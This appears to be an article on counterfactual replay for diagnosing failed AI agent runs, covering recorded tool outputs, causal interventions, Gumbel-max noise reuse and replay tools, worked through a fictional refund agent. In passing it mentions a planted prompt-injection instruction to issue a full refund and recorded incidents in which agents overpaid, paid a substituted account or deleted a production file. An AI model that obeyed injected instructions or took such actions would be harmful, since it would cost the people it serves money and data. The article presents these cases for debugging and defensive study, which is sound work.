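# Counterfactual replay of AI agent runs with recorded tool outputs

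## What an agent run records and what it means to replay one

Counterfactual replay is a method for finding out why an AI agent failed. An investigator uses the record of a failed run to restore it to an earlier point, changes one thing (most often a tool's output) and lets the agent continue. If the agent no longer fails, whatever the investigator replaced may have caused the failure; otherwise, the investigator looks for another cause.

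The more common way to diagnose a failed agent run is to read the finished transcript, or have another model read it, and identify the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader of a completed transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. Running the agent again under altered conditions is an attempt to separate the two, and it depends heavily on what the first run recorded.

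### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, usually a tool call, and reads the result before choosing the next. A tool can be a search engine, a database query, a shell command or a function that pays out money. The model only produces text, and an ordinary program around it, the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent. It assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of calls.

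Codex sends the whole conversation with every request, so each prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. An investigator who has saved the text up to some point, and still has access to the same model, can therefore send it the same text again. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items when it grows past a threshold. From then on, the text the model works from differs from the full log.

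Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a run as

s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y

where s₀ is the text the agent starts from, aₖ is the action at step k, and oₖ is the observation, meaning whatever the tool returns to the agent after that action. The last term, y, is the outcome, a score between 0 and 1 from a function that the investigator supplies. Shah also writes sₖ for the exact text from which the agent chooses aₖ. Unless the harness has shortened it, sₖ consists of s₀ plus every action and observation before step k. The choice itself is aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ): given that text, the model π assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and the run contains one draw from them. The same text could have led to a different action.

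A run's trajectory is the ordered record of its actions and observations, ending in an outcome. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares it to the execution trace that programmers inspect when they debug conventional software.

### A refund that went wrong

In a fictional example, a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer wants to return a pair of 240-euro headphones six weeks after buying them. Under the shop's current policy, the refund for a return this late is a quarter of the price, or 60 euros. An older version of the policy, still in the search index, allowed a full refund.

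| Step | Action | Observation | Change in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the ticket | The customer's request | None |
| 2 | Search for the refund policy | The outdated policy | None |
| 3 | Look up the order | Headphones, 240 euros, bought six weeks ago | None |
| 4 | Refund 240 euros | Confirmation of payment | 240 euros leave the shop's account |
| 5 | Email the customer | Confirmation of sending | A message reaches the customer |

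A suitable outcome function gives 1 if the refund equals 60 euros and 0 otherwise, so here y = 0. The agent issued the refund at step 4, but the misleading text arrived at step 2. Shah describes a similar case, in which a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. Shah calls it a category error to blame the step that issued the money, because that step only carried out a decision the agent had already made. The outdated policy may not have caused the 240 euro refund, since the agent might have overlooked the six weeks and refunded the full price under the current policy too.

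### History and environment state

The last column of the table has no counterpart in the notation. The agent decides what to do from its history, which is the text it sees at that moment (instructions, earlier actions and earlier observations). Its tools read and change the environment state, which is the condition of the files, databases, accounts and services. By step 5, the refund agent's history contains a line confirming the payment, and the bank balance in the environment state is 240 euros lower. If an investigator deletes that line from the history, the bank balance does not change.

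Pakhomov and Nijkamp build their definitions on this separation. They add a third component, process state, for things that live inside the running programs, such as open files or the position of a random-number generator. (Anyone moving between the papers should watch the letter s, which in Shah's notation means the history and in theirs the environment state.)

An agent's history and the state of its environment can change independently. When Codex shortens a conversation, the history changes but the files on disk do not. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found the reverse in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. They re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs, with no model involved. In four of those runs, one method of re-execution reproduced every printed output and the benchmark's verdict, but left rows in the phone app's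 database that differed from the original run's, including different password-reset codes. An agent reading the printed outputs could not have noticed the difference, at least until a later call accessed those rows.

The same gap appears when someone copies a log. Some agent systems store every event in an append-only log, which makes it easy to copy the first few events into a new log and continue differently from there. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, points out that the copy can omit an email or a charge from the abandoned part, but the email has still been sent and the charge still made. In the refund case, the problem appears even if the investigator goes back to step 2, before the agent had changed anything. If the order lookup at step 3 now queries the shop's live database, it will probably show that the order has already been refunded, and the agent will be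 answering a different question from the one it faced the first time.

A log that is good enough for monitoring may well lack the detail needed for replay. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend recording the name of each tool and the number of tokens the model consumed. Tool call arguments, tool results and messages are opt-in because they tend to be large and may contain private data. Under those defaults, the refund agent's log would show a call to a search tool at step 2 but none of the policy's text. By contrast, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a "replay bundle" for multi-agent systems that contains the task, the initial state, the configuration, every model and tool call with its response, the order of these events, and a graph of the dependencies between them.

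### Four activities that share a name

Authors use "replay" to mean quite different things, and evidence from one kind of replay does not carry over to another.

In the simplest sense, replaying a run means stepping through its log, and no part of the system has to run. A timeline of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is this kind of replay. Replaying the refund run this way would show the outdated policy coming in and then the money going out, but the viewer would have to guess how the two were connected.

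A program can also run again on its recorded inputs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), a tool for testing agents, offers this as "full replay". The code that connects the steps executes again, while every model call, tool call and routing decision returns its saved output. Chawla and Koul replayed six recorded incidents, including an oversized refund, 20 times and saw no divergence and no live model calls. Their recordings used simulated models, so the result shows that the replay mechanism works but provides little evidence about live models. Full replay lets a developer reproduce the same failure as often as necessary, but it cannot produce a new outcome because every response is recorded.

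How exact a replay is depends on what one compares. Nakajima separates seven claims that people can mean by "replay". For instance, a replayed run may match the original in the bytes of its log, the sequence of its actions, the decision it reaches, or the state of the outside world. An agent can reach the same decision through different actions, and an identical log is little evidence that the shop's bank account is in the same state.

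Counterfactual replay re-executes a run with one thing changed. The investigator gives the refund agent the same ticket, returns the current policy instead of the outdated one at step 2, and lets the model choose afresh from step 3 onwards. This replaces o₂ and keeps s₀, a₁, o₁ and a₂. Chronicle's main operation is similar. A developer adds, say, a cap to the refund tool, sends the agent's recorded request to the new code, and checks that the cap blocks the payment. Chawla and Koul use the changed run to test a repair, whereas an investigator wants to learn what the agent would have done.

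Lastly, a recording of a successful run can be used to automate the task. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Get Experience from Practice*, summarise such recordings into "experiences" that guide an agent through similar work later. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Good to Go*, stop using the model after the first run. In their example, an agent fetches the time, queries the weather in Beijing and appends the answer to a log file. Their engine then repeats those tool calls on a schedule with fresh values. There is no failure to explain, and any departure from the recording counts as a defect.

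In reinforcement learning, "experience replay" means using stored experience to help train a policy. *ChemWorld* (2026), which describes simulated chemical environments for agents, distinguishes its exact replay from this.

### From debuggers to agents

The technique comes from software debugging, where bugs are often hard to reproduce. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger that began at Mozilla. It relies on processors being mostly deterministic, meaning that the same instructions on the same inputs give the same results. rr draws a boundary around a program and records whatever crosses it, chiefly the operating system's answers to the program's requests and the exact moments at which something interrupted the program. Later it runs the program again and feeds the recording back in, supplying the recorded effects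 of file system operations instead of performing them. If the recording is complete, the program passes through the same states as before, and a programmer can work backwards from a crash.

Web developers use a simpler version of replay to test programs that depend on somebody else's website, which may be down or have changed. VCR, a Ruby library, saves the site's responses to a file (a "cassette") the first time a test runs and returns them from that file on later runs. According to rOpenSci's *vcr* (2018), VCR dates from 2010, and developers had ported it to 15 other languages by 2018. Shah cites rr as the model for replaying agents, and Wang and colleagues name both rr and VCR-style testing as forerunners.

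Changing something before a replay is not new either. *Transparent Mutable Replay for Multicore Debugging and Patch Validation* (Viennot, Nair and Nieh, 2013) describes a system that replays a recorded execution with a modified version of the application, such as one with extra print statements or a bug fix.

An agent differs from a patched application in how it continues after the change. The patched application is still deterministic code, and rr can rely on the processor to execute it the same way each time. A language model samples each action from a distribution, and the output of a model on a provider's servers can vary even at settings meant to remove the randomness. If one continuation of the refund run ends in a refund of 60 euros, that may therefore be due to the new policy text or to chance. To account for this, Shah runs the agent forward many times from the same point and reports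 how often each outcome occurs.

The model may also request something that is not in the record. After reading the current policy, the refund agent might request the delivery date to check whether the return really is late, but the record has no answer because the original run never asked for it. Older tools treat this as an error. According to VCR.py's *Usage* page, the Python version of VCR by default refuses any request that is missing from an existing cassette. Chronicle likewise stops when the agent's code reaches a recorded step more often than it did in the original run. This is sensible for a software test, because the error alerts the developer that the program's behaviour has changed. In a counterfactual replay, however, the investigator hopes to see changed behaviour. Requesting the delivery date may lead the agent to the right refund, but the investigator has to supply a date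 to find out.

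## What is changed and what is held fixed

An investigator needs to decide what the experiment should find out before supplying a delivery date or anything else the record lacks. For example, the question "Would the agent have refunded 60 euros if the search had returned the current policy?" leaves open whether the agent's random sampling stays the same, whether the shop's other records change along with the policy, and what happens to money that has already left the account. Different choices on these points can give different answers about the same failure, because they lead to different experiments.

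### A run as a set of equations

A structural causal model is a way of writing down what depends on what. Each variable has an equation that computes it from the variables that directly influence it, plus a noise term for chance and whatever else the equation omits. Once every noise term has a value, the equations determine everything else. Shah treats an agent run as such a model. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, do the same and write out the noise. With the environment state as a separate variable, step k becomes

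aₖ = f(sₖ, uₖ)

(oₖ, eₖ₊₁) = g(eₖ, aₖ, vₖ)

Here sₖ is the history, eₖ is the environment state, uₖ is the random draws used to sample the model's words, and vₖ is random events in the environment, such as a network timeout. The function f represents the model and its sampler, and g represents the tools. Appending aₖ and oₖ to sₖ gives the next history.

An intervention, which Shah writes as do(·), replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. For example, setting o₂ to the current policy overrides the search tool's equation at step 2, while the model's equation still produces a₃.

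### Five possible changes

Shah's software implements five interventions. Applied to the refund run, they could look like this:

| Change | What the investigator replaces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the decision | The random draws behind aₖ | At step 4, the agent chooses again after reading the same outdated policy and the same order |
| Force an action | aₖ | At step 3, the agent searches for the policy a second time |
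| Replace an observation | oₖ | At step 2, the search returns the current policy |
| Edit the history | sₖ | Before step 4, the investigator deletes the outdated policy from the text |
| Swap the model | f, from step k onwards | From step 3, a different model handles the request |

Redrawing is the null intervention because it leaves the agent's situation unchanged. If the agent pays 60 euros in a third of the redraws at step 4, it could have recovered even with the misleading text still in its context.

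An investigator who forces an action has to leave the agent something to decide. Forcing a 60-euro refund at step 4 makes y = 1 by definition, so it explains nothing. Forcing a second search is more informative because the agent still has to decide what to do with the results.

Replacing an observation and editing the history can produce identical text. If the investigator puts the current policy into the history just before step 3, the agent reads exactly what it would have read had the search returned that policy. If the edit is made just before step 4, the two can differ, because the history then also contains the order lookup, which the agent chose after reading the outdated policy. The edit keeps that lookup, although the agent might have done something else at step 3 under the current policy.

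Swapping the model helps in choosing a model but only weakly explains the original model's error. A more careful model might check the policy's date and pay the right amount, even if the outdated policy misled the original model.

### Fresh draws or the same draws

Suppose the investigator replaces o₂ with the current policy. To estimate how often the agent then overpays, P(y = 0 | do(o₂ = current policy)), the investigator lets the agent continue many times with fresh random draws and counts the failures. This is an intervention. The investigator can also ask what this particular run would have done with the same random draws, which is a counterfactual in the strict sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

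Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) complain in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that language model researchers often conflate interventions and counterfactuals. For example, *Project Ariadne* (2026), a method for checking whether an agent's stated reasoning drives its answer, replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one, samples the later steps afresh, and calls the result a counterfactual answer. In Pearl's terms this is an intervention, as are Shah's five operations. The loose usage does little harm as long as nobody takes a rate across resampled runs as showing what would have happened in one particular run.

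An invented example shows how much the success rate with fresh random draws can differ from the share of failures that the current policy would correct with the same draws. Suppose the agent overpays in 80 of every 100 runs with the outdated policy and in 30 of every 100 with the current one, and otherwise pays the right amount. With fresh draws, the current policy leads to the right refund 70% of the time. Now suppose the investigator could try each of 100 sets of random draws under both policies. If the 30 sets that fail under the current policy all fail under the outdated one too, the current policy corrects 50 of the 80 failures, or 62.5%. If instead the 20 sets that succeed under the outdated policy all fail under the current one, along with only 10 of the other 80, it corrects 70 of the 80, or 87.5%. Both cases fit the measured rates, so more runs with fresh draws couldn't show which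 is true.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, discuss the same problem for medical treatments. The problem can be resolved by assuming monotonicity, meaning that a change that helps on average never turns a success into a failure. That assumption would give 62.5% here. They call such assumptions plausible but untestable. For an agent, even the plausibility is debatable, because the current policy might be longer than the old one and confuse the agent in a run where it would otherwise have succeeded by chance.

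A replay from a branch point reuses the original run's record up to that point. If the replay makes fresh random draws from there on, it discards only what could be inferred from the rest of the recording about the original run's random draws.

### Keeping the random draws

Pearl's procedure for a strict counterfactual has three steps: inferring which noise values are consistent with what happened (abduction), making the change (action), and running the equations forward with the inferred noise (prediction). For the refund run, the investigator would infer u₃, u₄ and u₅ from the agent's recorded words, set o₂ to the current policy, and let the agent continue with the inferred values.

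An investigator can hold a model's randomness fixed only if it can be separated from the model's calculations. A language model gives every token v (a word or a piece of one) a score ℓ(v), and ordinary sampling picks v with probability proportional to exp ℓ(v). The Gumbel-max trick instead draws a number g(v) for each token from the Gumbel distribution, for which P(g ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)), and picks the token with the largest ℓ(v) + g(v). Each token has the same probability as under ordinary sampling, but all the randomness is now in g. Because g does not depend on the prompt, an investigator can change the prompt and reuse the same g.

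Imagine that the refund agent is about to write the amount and that only two tokens are possible, with the same probabilities as above. The outdated policy gives "240" a probability of 0.8 and "60" a probability of 0.2, while the current policy gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With the logarithms of these probabilities as scores, two runs might go as follows:

| Noise for "240" | Noise for "60" | Under the outdated policy | Under the current policy |
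|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 240 (0.28 against −1.31) | 60 (−0.70 against −0.06) |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 240 (1.28 against −1.31) | 240 (0.30 against −0.06) |

Both runs failed in the same way, but only the run in the top row would have succeeded under the current policy. Of the noise values that lead to 240 under the outdated policy, 62.5% lead to 60 under the current one. This is lower than the 70% for freshly drawn noise because a run's failure is evidence that its noise favored 240.

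The 62.5% also matches the monotonic answer, but this follows from the construction and doesn't tell us anything new about the agent. Oberst and Sontag prove that Gumbel-max sampling has a property they call counterfactual stability: the result can switch to an alternative only if the change multiplied the alternative's probability by a larger factor than the original result's. Other samplers lack this property. One common sampler lays the results end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where a random number lands. Reordering the results leaves their probabilities the same but can alter the counterfactual. In Oberst and Sontag's example with four results, one ordering turns result 2 into result 3, even though the change made result 3 less likely and left result 2's probability the same.

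Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a Gumbel-max sampler into two small open models. In one test, they took a model's story about a Captain Lyra, renamed her Maeve in the first sentence, and had the model regenerate the rest. With fresh random draws, the new version diverged from the original after a few tokens. When they reused the original draws, it matched for longer, but Maeve was reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra had ended up alone. An apparently irrelevant edit can therefore change a story's ending even when the random draws are held fixed. Across 4,000 edited outputs, though, reusing the draws kept the text closer to the original on average.

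Chatzi and colleagues saved the state of the random-number generator as the model generated text. Agent logs seldom include this state, so Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards from finished text. They randomly sample noise values that would have made the model choose each recorded token. Many values fit, so the method produces a range of possible counterfactuals. It also requires the model's scores for every token.

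An agent's environment has its own randomness. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) studied an agent that configures an emulated 5G base station at an operator's request and reports back. They wanted to predict what would have happened if the operator had made a different request. They reused the agent's random draws but had to estimate those of the mobile network, so they trained a neural network to infer the random conditions from the recorded measurements. To find the true answer, they reran the emulator with its original seed. Over 100 test cases, the mean error in predicting data throughput was 0.15 for a simplified simulator using the inferred conditions, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of the emulator with new random conditions. But their agent acts only once before reporting, whereas a tool-using agent may act hundreds of times.

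*Twin Rollouts* (2026) illustrates the benefit with a video-generation model. When two versions of a scene are generated from the same noise, the parts that the change should not affect stay nearly identical. With different noise, those parts also vary randomly, so nobody can attribute a difference in a single pair of videos to the change.

### Where shared draws break down

Each noise value is tied to a position in the text. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) recovers noise from student essays to generate improved versions that stay close to the originals. Its algorithm gives the tenth token of the new text the noise from the tenth token of the old one, and uses fresh noise once the old text runs out. If the refund agent adds one word early in its reply, the noise originally used to choose the amount will be used to choose a different word, and an extra tool call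 shifts whole steps out of alignment. Reusing the random seed misaligns the noise even sooner because, as Chatzi and colleagues point out, a continuation starts partway through the text, so the generator's first draw is applied to the wrong token.

The same token can also mean something different in the counterfactual run. Pona and colleagues give the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Gumbel-max inference makes the recorded token more likely, so it predicts a reckless action from an agent that chose cautiously. The same problem arises when a refund agent opens "result 2" from a list of search results and the list then changes. Pona and colleagues suggest classifying actions by meaning (such as cautious or courageous), inferring the noise at the level of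 those categories, and then choosing an action that fits. This method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but its answer depends on which categories are chosen.

An investigator may have no control over the random draws of a model on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to such a model, byte for byte with the same seed, and none of the four completions they could compare matched. All 34 calls matched on a server they controlled. The sample is tiny, but Shah also considers it hard to share draws across diverging agent runs and leaves the problem for later work.

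Strict counterfactuals are mostly feasible for models that run on the investigator's own hardware with tools whose randomness is under control. For many purposes, an intervention is enough. Averaging strict counterfactuals over all possible noise should give the interventional rate, as Pona and colleagues prove for their own method. A shop deciding whether to clean up its search index needs that rate. Someone deciding whether the outdated policy is to blame for one customer's refund would prefer the strict counterfactual, but will usually have to rely on the rate.

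### What the agent reads and what has happened in the world

An early mistake can affect later steps through the agent's history, through the environment state, or through both. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, separates such routes with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself influence the disease. The drug's total effect includes whatever the aspirin does. Its controlled direct effect compares treatment with no treatment while everyone takes the same prescribed amount of aspirin. If Y is the outcome, x the treatment, x* its absence, z the aspirin dose and u everything else about the patient, this effect is

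Yₓ,z(u) − Yₓ*,z(u)

The two effects can differ greatly. If the drug works only when taken with aspirin, it has no direct effect when the aspirin dose is held at zero, even though patients who take both recover.

For an agent, the text it reads corresponds to the drug, and the environment state corresponds to the aspirin. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that editing the history while holding the environment state fixed aims to measure the controlled direct effect of what the agent reads, given the state the environment had reached. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to branch before the mistake or change the history and the environment together.

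Replacing the outdated policy with the current one at step 2 of the refund run, and letting the tools respond to the agent's new actions, measures the total effect of the change. No money has moved at that step, and if the agent pays 60 euros, the account falls by 60 euros. By step 5, the agent has already paid 240 euros. Putting the current policy into the history then can show whether the agent would notice the overpayment and mention it in its email. If it does not, that is not evidence that the outdated policy was harmless at step 4.

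An experiment that edits only what the agent reads would not measure the effect of changes in the state of the world, which can be large. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix one bug after another in the same software project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the benchmark reset the project to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

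### Four ways to edit a history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of history manipulation, each suited to a different explanation of a failure.

To make a healed history, the investigator either corrects the agent's errors in place or replaces the history with an ideal one. If the refund agent wrote "this customer qualifies for a full refund" before looking up the order, the investigator could correct that sentence and see whether the agent still overpays. This tests whether the agent overpays because of its own earlier mistake.

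A provenance swap keeps the words and changes who appears to have produced them. For instance, the outdated policy could be moved from the search result to the customer's message, to test whether the agent believed it because it came from a search tool. Chen and colleagues, whom Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, did this with false claims in mathematical and logical reasoning. Models explicitly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it no longer appeared as their own thought.

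A placebo history has the same number of tokens and turns as the original but harmless or idealised content. It is useful because a long history might impair an agent regardless of its content. In repeated social dilemmas, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 rounds in a model's history with invented records of cooperation, and the model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. The length stayed the same, so the content must have caused the increase. The increase was smaller in weaker models.

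Counterfactual injection inserts an error, an old value or a summary where there was none. An investigator might take a run in which a refund agent found the current policy, insert the outdated one, and check whether the agent now overpays. Min and colleagues did something similar with summaries. At 590 points in AppWorld runs, they let an agent continue from a newly shortened history and, for comparison, from a less shortened one.

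Pakhomov and Nijkamp have also designed an experiment that combines these manipulations, but they have not run it. It would change only the agent's own text and keep the user's messages, the tool outputs and the environment identical, so it would not include replacing the search result at step 2.

They warn against pairing a corrected history with a state that still contains the error. Suppose the investigator restores the refund run to step 5 and edits the history to show a payment of 60 euros, but the account is still 240 euros lower. No actual run could have produced this combination, which they call off-support. If the agent checks the account before writing its email, it finds a payment that contradicts its history, and whatever it does next is a reaction to the investigator's edit. The investigator can avoid this by restoring the run to a point before the payment, or by correcting the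 account as well as the history.

### When an altered observation does not fit

Replacing a tool result can cause a similar problem even when no payment is involved. Suppose the shop set the "refund eligibility" field in its order database to "full" under the old policy. If the investigator replaces the search result, the agent reads a database entry at step 3 that contradicts the new result. This happens because setting o₂ in the equations doesn't change the environment state, so the database returns the same entry as before.

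Whether this contradiction is a flaw depends on which event the investigator wants to simulate. If the event is a refresh of the search index alone, the old entry would still be in the database, and the contradiction should stay in the replay. A refund of 240 euros would then suggest that refreshing the index is not enough. If the event is an update of all the shop's systems, the investigator has to change the database entry too. It is best to choose the event before the replay, because otherwise the investigator can pick whichever version gives the more convenient answer.

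An investigator who removes an error message has to put something in its place. Suppose the refund tool reported a timeout at step 4, the agent tried again, and the customer received two payments. If the investigator leaves the result blank, the agent may well treat that as a failure too. Replacing the message with a confirmation is a sensible way to test whether the timeout led to the second payment, provided that the account shows exactly one payment when the agent continues. If the investigator deletes the call as well as the message, the agent must decide again whether to pay at all, so the account should show no payment. If the investigator removes the message only after the second call, the history contains a retry for no apparent reason.

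An altered observation may also prevent the failure by giving the agent the answer. If the new search result reads "refund 60 euros for this order", the agent will probably comply, whatever caused the original mistake. A real policy page would not mention the order. The replacement should contain only what the tool would have returned in the imagined situation.

Even a realistic replacement may help for the wrong reason, so it is worth testing the same text elsewhere in the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe REFLECT, a method that inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation and reruns the agent. Its controls include a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. In the refund run, the investigator could add "refund 60 euros for this order" to the ticket at step 1 and leave the outdated policy in place. If the agent then pays 60 euros as often as it did with the replacement, the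 hint is enough to explain the improvement, and the experiment provides no evidence that the outdated policy caused the error.

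## Supplying tool results from the record

After the investigator decides what to change, a program has to supply everything else the agent reads. Most of it can come from the record of the original run. A saved ticket, for example, is exactly what the agent saw the first time. But if the agent requests something the original run never fetched, the record has no result to supply.

### Intercepting a call

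The replay program has to sit between the agent and its tools. Chronicle, the testing tool by Chawla and Koul, does this with a one-line annotation on each function that calls the model, calls a tool or chooses the next step. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes a recorder that works from inside the running program and catches calls to the standard OpenAI and Anthropic libraries. Either way, a call goes through roughly these steps:

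1. The agent's code calls a function, such as a search for "refund policy".
2. The replay program catches the call before it executes and computes a key from it. The key may be the function's name and a running count, or a hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole request.
3. The program looks for that key in the record.
4. If it finds a match, it returns the saved result, and the search engine never receives the query.
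5. If it finds none, or if the investigator has marked the call to run live, it follows a rule chosen in advance.

In the refund run, the replay uses saved results for the first two steps, except for the policy, which the investigator replaces. The live model then makes the third decision.

### What the record must hold

The record has to at least pair each request with its response, in order. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives a longer list as part of the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH) protocol. The list includes errors, the agent's final answer and how the surrounding program interpreted that answer. The record should keep retries separate from the attempts they follow. If the refund tool timed out and the agent tried again, a record of only the second attempt would omit the reason for the second payment.

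The replay should also return errors in their original form, because a raised exception triggers the agent's error-handling code, while a saved description of the failure may not. NovaFabric re-raises recorded errors from the model libraries during replay, but Chronicle can't yet do this for the calls it serves from the record.

NovaFabric's less detailed recording levels keep only hashes of some tool results. A hash shows whether a result has changed, but the replay program cannot recover the result from it to give to the agent.

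For each model call, the record needs to include the model version, the sampling settings and the tool descriptions in the prompt, because the live part of the replay depends on all three. For example, rewording the refund tool's description might change how readily the agent uses it.

These details should describe what the program actually sent. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs for Anthropic's models listed the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) as zero, but the requests had left this setting out, so the provider's default applied. When the program could not find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default label, which the logs do not distinguish from a real decision. Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* (2026) therefore separates capture fidelity, meaning whether the record preserves what actually ran, from whether a replay matches the record.

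Some inputs never pass through a tool. If the refund agent's code calculates the age of the purchase from today's date, headphones that were six weeks old in the original run will be more than four months old in a replay three months later. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system called ActiveGraph, which addresses this by requiring components to take times from recorded events and identifiers from a generator that produces the same ones on every replay. ActiveGraph does not enforce this rule in advance, but a strict replay fails at the first event that differs from the record. In Chronicle, an unpredictable call that the developer forgot to annotate runs live, and no check detects it.

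### Matching a call to its saved result

Chronicle matches by name and occurrence: the third call to a function gets the third saved result for that function, whatever its arguments. A stricter rule requires the same request, arguments included, at the same position in the run. ActiveGraph ignores position and looks up a tool result by the tool's name and arguments. The three rules handle the refund agent's calls quite differently:

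| What the agent does in the replay | Name and occurrence | Position and full request | Name and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the customer's two orders in reverse order | Returns each order in place of the other | No match | Returns the right orders |
| Searches for "policy on refunds" instead of "refund policy" | Returns the saved policy | No match | No match |
| Checks the account balance before and after paying, as in the original run | Returns the two balances in turn | Returns the two balances in turn | Cannot tell the two requests apart |
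| Refunds 60 euros instead of 240 | Returns a confirmation for 240 euros | No match | No match |

Matching tool calls to saved results by name and occurrence can give the agent a wrong result without warning. Matching by position and full request avoids this but misses saved results that would have been usable. In a counterfactual replay, an undetected wrong result is usually worse than a missed one, because the agent's reaction to the wrong result looks like an effect of the new policy.

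None of the rules handles the last row well. The investigator hopes to see a refund of 60 euros, but the original run contains no confirmation for that amount. A replay that stops at the first unmatched call would stop every time the agent issued that refund, so the refund tool needs a stand-in that can confirm any amount.

When replay matches model calls on the full request, each request includes the agent's history, so no later request matches the record once that history contains the current policy. In ActiveGraph's permissive mode, those requests go to the live model, while an order lookup with the same order number can still use the saved result. Under name-and-occurrence matching, the third model call would get its old reply regardless of the current policy, unless the investigator had marked that call as live.

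A looser matching rule can still supply a recorded result for the reworded search. The tool simulator in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) checks whether a call means the same as a saved one. But such a rule might also match "refund policy" with "refund policy for late returns", a difference worth 180 euros here.

### Chronicle's cut-point replay

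Chronicle saves each call as an unchangeable "envelope" containing its input, its output and details such as the model version and sampling settings. It labels the envelopes by function and count, so three model calls become agent[1], agent[2] and agent[3]. Full replay returns the saved output for every call. Cut-point replay runs whichever calls the developer chooses live, optionally with new code, and returns the saved outputs for the rest.

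In one of the six incidents that Chawla and Koul recorded, a customer asked a trading agent to sell about $1,000 of shares, but the agent read the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000, worth about $190,000. The cut-point test returns the saved first model reply, which contains the mistaken order. It then runs the order tool live with a new cap and checks that the cap blocks the sale. The other incidents are a refund that used an order number as the amount, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file.

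Chronicle's check for extra or missing calls only counts them, so it misses the reversed order lookups in the table above. Chawla and Koul write that a digest sensitive to the sequence of calls would detect the reversal with little overhead, but the version they tested doesn't have one.

In all six incidents, the cut-point test failed the faulty code and passed both the corrected code and a harmless edit. A test that served every call from the record failed all three versions every time, because it returned the saved unsafe result without running the tool. But Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the mechanism works.

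Their mutation study is more informative. They made 192 altered copies, or mutants, of the corrected tools, each with one small change such as replacing > with ≥. A test "kills" a mutant if its verdict on the mutant differs from its verdict on the unaltered tool. The cut-point tests killed 51 mutants, and the tests that served everything from the record killed none.

No test based on these recordings could have killed 110 of the 141 surviving mutants, because each recorded failure exercises a tool on only one input. These mutants' changes either were in code that the input never reached or did not alter the tool's decision on it. The other 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignore, such as a status label, but still blocked the unsafe action. The cut-point tests killed 51 of the 82 mutants that change behaviour on the recorded input, or 62%.

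The main limitation is that the simulated model always gives the same replies, so the outcome was predictable even when Chronicle ran the second model call live. Each incident also has only three steps (a model call, a tool call and another model call), with no loops or retries, and Chronicle can't record tool calls that run in parallel. The study therefore supports using cut-point replay to test a repaired tool, but not to find out how a real model reacts to a changed result.

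### When the agent requests something new

Suppose the current policy counts the return period from the day of delivery. After reading the policy, the refund agent requests the carrier's delivery note, which nobody fetched in the original run.

Khatchadourian distinguishes two designs. In a live rerun, the agent calls the real tools again, so any difference from the original run may come from the agent or from changes in the tools' responses. In a controlled replay, the investigator freezes the environment or fixes a policy for answering tool calls. Saved responses alone are not enough, because the agent may make different calls, and the investigator needs an explicit rule for calls that match nothing in the record. The "mock" replay in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a new model the tool outputs from an old investigation and compares the conclusions. This method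 works only as long as the new model makes the same calls as the old one.

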